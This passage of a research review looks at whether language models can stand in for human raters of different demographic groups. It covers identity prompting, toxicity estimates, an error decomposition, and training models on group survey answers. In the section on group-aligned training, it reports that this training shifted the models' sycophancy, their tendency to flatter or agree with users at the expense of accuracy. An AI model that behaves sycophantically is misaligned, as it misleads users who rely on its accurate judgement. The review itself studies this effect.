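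When told to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote in one response that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border. A sighted person pretending to be blind might well bring up sight, but a blind person's opinion on immigration needn't have anything to do with it.

The models also gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. The researchers sorted the written answers into five categories, and a hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only about three. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns. Human participants described more complicated situations, such as that of a participant who uses both "he" and "they". Making GPT-4's output more random didn't make its answers as varied as people's, and the text became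 incoherent at the highest setting tested.

Angelina Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to how models learn from text, which they say rewards the most likely answer. This is doubtful as it stands, because a model minimises its error in such training by reproducing the true proportions of different answers, not by always giving the most common one. Later tuning is a more plausible cause for many models. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, the base models averaged 0.92 and the tuned models 0.27 on a measure of spread where 1 means equal probability for all five answers and 0 means certainty about one.

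The most relevant result for evaluators comes from a task in which Angelina Wang and colleagues compared how people and models judged whether a message was toxic. On this task, the models' answers were no closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to members' own answers, and demographic identity made little difference to anyone's answers. The researchers accept that replacing human raters with models may sometimes be permissible for such work, for example when hand-labelling a dataset would cost too much. But the models' answers were still too uniform, so the result doesn't justify using them to estimate how divided a group is.

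They also tested less stereotyped ways of prompting. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre often produced answers closer to those of Black men than using the label "Black man" did. An evaluator who only wants varied reactions to a product doesn't need demographic labels, since random descriptions of people's hobbies and pets produced at least as much variety in most models. Such descriptions also avoid the essentialism that critics of identity prompts object to.

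### When one model is worth several raters

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for using models. It argues that a single member of a group is a poor source for the group's average, because she can report her own judgement but doesn't know what everyone else thinks. A model asked what percentage of women would call a comment toxic estimates the average directly, and may come closer to it than one woman's yes or no.

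The test used 120 online comments. About 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people had rated each one, and the share of each group that called it toxic served as the correct answer. Other people and a range of models then estimated those shares without seeing the ratings. A single model estimate of the share for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. It was also more accurate than one person's guess, even when that person was a woman.

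Their explanation divides the mean squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

The bias μ is how far the estimates are off on average. V is the variance of a single estimate around that average, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Only the last term shrinks as k grows, so when errors are correlated, averaging cannot reduce the variance below γV.

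Randomly chosen women who report their own judgements give an unbiased estimate of women's average, and their errors are independent, but their answers vary a lot. If 70 percent of women call a comment toxic, the variance of one woman's yes-or-no answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that always overestimates the percentage by 20 points has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, about the same as the expected squared error from averaging five women's answers (0.21/5 = 0.042). Averaging 50 women's answers reduces the error to about 0.004, while asking the model 50 times leaves it at 0.04.

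A model that is "as good as three to five raters" can still make large errors. Four women's ratings of that comment would typically miss the true share of women who call it toxic by about 23 points, or by 15 points if that share were 90 percent. A model of similar accuracy can help someone who would otherwise ask one or two people, but it can't reliably detect a ten-point gap between groups on a single reply.

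People who guessed at a group's view tended to underestimate how many of its members would object to a comment. They generally did worse when the group was not their own, most clearly when women predicted men's judgements. Amin and colleagues suggest that two kinds of bias add up, because a person may think of unrepresentative acquaintances and also read the comment by her own standards. If each error lowers her estimate by 10 percentage points, the squared bias is (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04, twice the 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 that the two errors would contribute separately. Amin and colleagues expect biases to add up less in models, whose errors come from different stages of training.

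They call their evidence for that last point soft. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, tuning cut the variance of the estimates about 33-fold but raised the average bias from about 1 point to about 10. Like the comparison of base and tuned models above, this suggests that tuning makes answers steadier but moves them further from what people think.

### Where Amin and colleagues expect models to fail

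Amin and colleagues don't recommend models for every group. On the smaller DICES set of chatbot conversations, all 16 models they tested made larger errors as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. Some of the increase may come from the human averages, which are noisier for small groups. Several models became more accurate when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men with little education.

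A more revealing test measured how well models predict which comments two groups differ on. For each comment, the researchers calculated the real gap between the groups and the gap in the model's estimates, then correlated the real and estimated gaps across comments. A model that gives sensible averages but the same number for every group would score about zero.

| Estimates from | Women and men | Men and non-binary people |
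|---|---|---|
| Humans, about their own group | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.34 | Comparable to humans |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The best models detected differences between women's and men's ratings of the comments about as well as people did, though neither did well. People were significantly better than several of the models at detecting differences between men's and non-binary people's ratings. Women and non-binary people rated the comments so similarly that there was little difference to detect.

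The study covers only toxicity and conversational safety, and Amin and colleagues warn against extending its results to political or cultural values without further testing. They also note that an average leaves out disagreement within the group, and that some decisions require the affected people to take part no matter how accurate a model's estimate is. A consistent but wrong estimate can also mislead, because getting the same answer repeatedly makes it look reliable.

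### Why the studies disagree

In the two main studies, Amin and colleagues compared a model with a few people, while Occhipinti and colleagues compared the same model with and without a profile. A model can beat three raters at estimating women's average rating because it can predict roughly how many people object to a given insult, and still get worse when an evaluator mentions women. Both studies found that models capture some, but not much, of how groups differ.

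The wording of the question probably accounts for some of the rest. A model can answer "What percentage of women would object?" with 55. Telling it "You are a woman" pushes it towards one person's answer, although the probabilities it assigns to the five letters can still express uncertainty. Amin and colleagues cite a finding by Meister and colleagues that models describe a group's distribution of opinions more accurately than they simulate it through role-play. Sun and colleagues avoided "you" by asking how offensive "a White person" would find a text, but still got mixed results, perhaps because they asked about one person rather than a share of the group.

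Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because both studies included Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models, some of them the same size. But Amin and colleagues found that whether a model beat human guesses about the group could depend on which model was used. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at predicting how groups differ. A direct test would give the same models the same comments with three questions: what percentage of women would object, what percentage of people would object, and how the model would answer as a woman. If the first two answers were equally close to women's ratings, mentioning women would not have improved the estimate.

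Reasoning before answering made many models' estimates less accurate in Amin and colleagues' study. The reasoning they inspected often shifted from estimating how many people would object to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. Given a comment that included "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42 percent of them would call it toxic, when 89 percent did. Reasoning tended to lower the estimates, which improved them for a model that had started too high but worsened them for those that had started too low. By contrast, in Yifan Wang and colleagues' study of three datasets, reasoning about profiles improved estimates for the whole population. Evaluators should test reasoning on their own task before relying on it.

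### Training models on a group's answers

If a group label in the prompt is a poor guide to the group's judgements, developers can instead train the model on what members of the group said. The result depends on how developers handle disagreement among those members.

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found wide disagreement within countries in the World Values Survey, so they wanted to avoid crude national labels. They described each respondent by 11 attributes, including country, age, income, occupation and religion, and trained models to predict the person's answers. If people with identical profiles gave different answers to a question, the researchers deleted all of those answers before training. They would delete all ten answers even if nine out of ten people agreed.

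This removed about 9 percent of the samples, which Zhu and colleagues describe as noise. They call the remaining 56,152 "high-consensus", but only about a third of the original samples came from profiles that more than one respondent shared. Most of the "high-consensus" samples therefore record a single respondent's answer. The model learns to give that answer for anyone with the same profile, and to write out a chain of reasoning that links it to the respondent's religion or income.

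Their trained eight-billion-parameter model predicted 48.6 percent of answers correctly for new profiles in the same ten countries, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o (48.5 percent). The model was still wrong more than half the time, even though the same filter had removed people from the test data whose answers differed from those of others with the same profile.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four small models to represent the views of 13 American groups, such as Democrats, women and people on low incomes. They used survey data to find each group's most common answer to a question, then trained the model to prefer a reply arguing for that answer over one arguing for any other. They dropped replies that hedged, as well as questions on which all the groups being compared had the same most common answer.

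In the 55/45 example, this method would train the model for A to always call the reply offensive and the model for B to never do so. A ten-point gap between the groups would become total disagreement, and the views of 45 percent of each group would be lost. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards disagreement within groups, and that the trained model reproduces a group's most common view "and not its range". They also had to exclude people who leaned towards neither party.

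The training taught the models about particular groups. On questions where groups had different most common answers, a trained model chose its own group's answer 40.6 percent of the time, up from 29.1 percent before training. With only a demographic label in the prompt, the figure was 30.2 percent. But with equal amounts of training, the models for women improved about three times as much as those for men.

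Training also changed the models' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers measured this with factual questions and with posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, excluding posts that revealed much about the poster's identity. Models trained on Democrats' answers affirmed these posters more than before, while models trained on Republicans' answers affirmed them less. The Democrat models were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Because the changes went in different directions, a single sycophancy score would have hidden much of the change.

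These results don't show that Democrats want flattery or that Republicans dislike it. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model that has learned one side's views on family obligations may judge a family quarrel differently without deferring to the person who describes it. They also trained each version only once, so some of the differences between groups could be due to chance variation in training.

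*Demographic Pluralism*, a method from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), is designed to keep the disagreement and needs no training on survey answers. A language model picks the attributes relevant to a question, and public statistics supply the share of the population in each category. The method multiplies these shares to estimate the size of each combined group, which assumes that attributes such as religion and education are unrelated. A model then writes several perspectives for each group, and another model predicts how someone with each perspective would answer. The method averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

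Wu and colleagues compared the results with real opinion distributions for 28,763 country-question pairs. Their method had 8 to 26 percent less error than an earlier method that used one model for each broad community, and it also had less error than simply telling a model the country. Asking the model to reason through several viewpoints without this structure usually did worse than asking it directly, which is further evidence that reasoning alone doesn't help.

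The method keeps minority views within a group, but it weights every perspective in the group equally, so a view that 2 percent of members hold can count as much as one that 70 percent hold. A language model also removes combinations of attributes that it rates as implausible, some of which may describe real people. Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated size, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from spreading out the model's answers rather than from accurately representing what each group thinks.

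Training on the full spread of survey answers avoids both inventing proportions and deleting minorities, but it isn't reliably better. Wu and colleagues tested one such method, by Cao and colleagues, on new questions. With one of four models, its predicted distributions were clearly closer to the real ones (a distance of 0.217 against 0.292). It did worse with the other three, and with one of them the distance reached 0.539. The method also needs survey answers from real people, so a developer using it still has to pay for raters.
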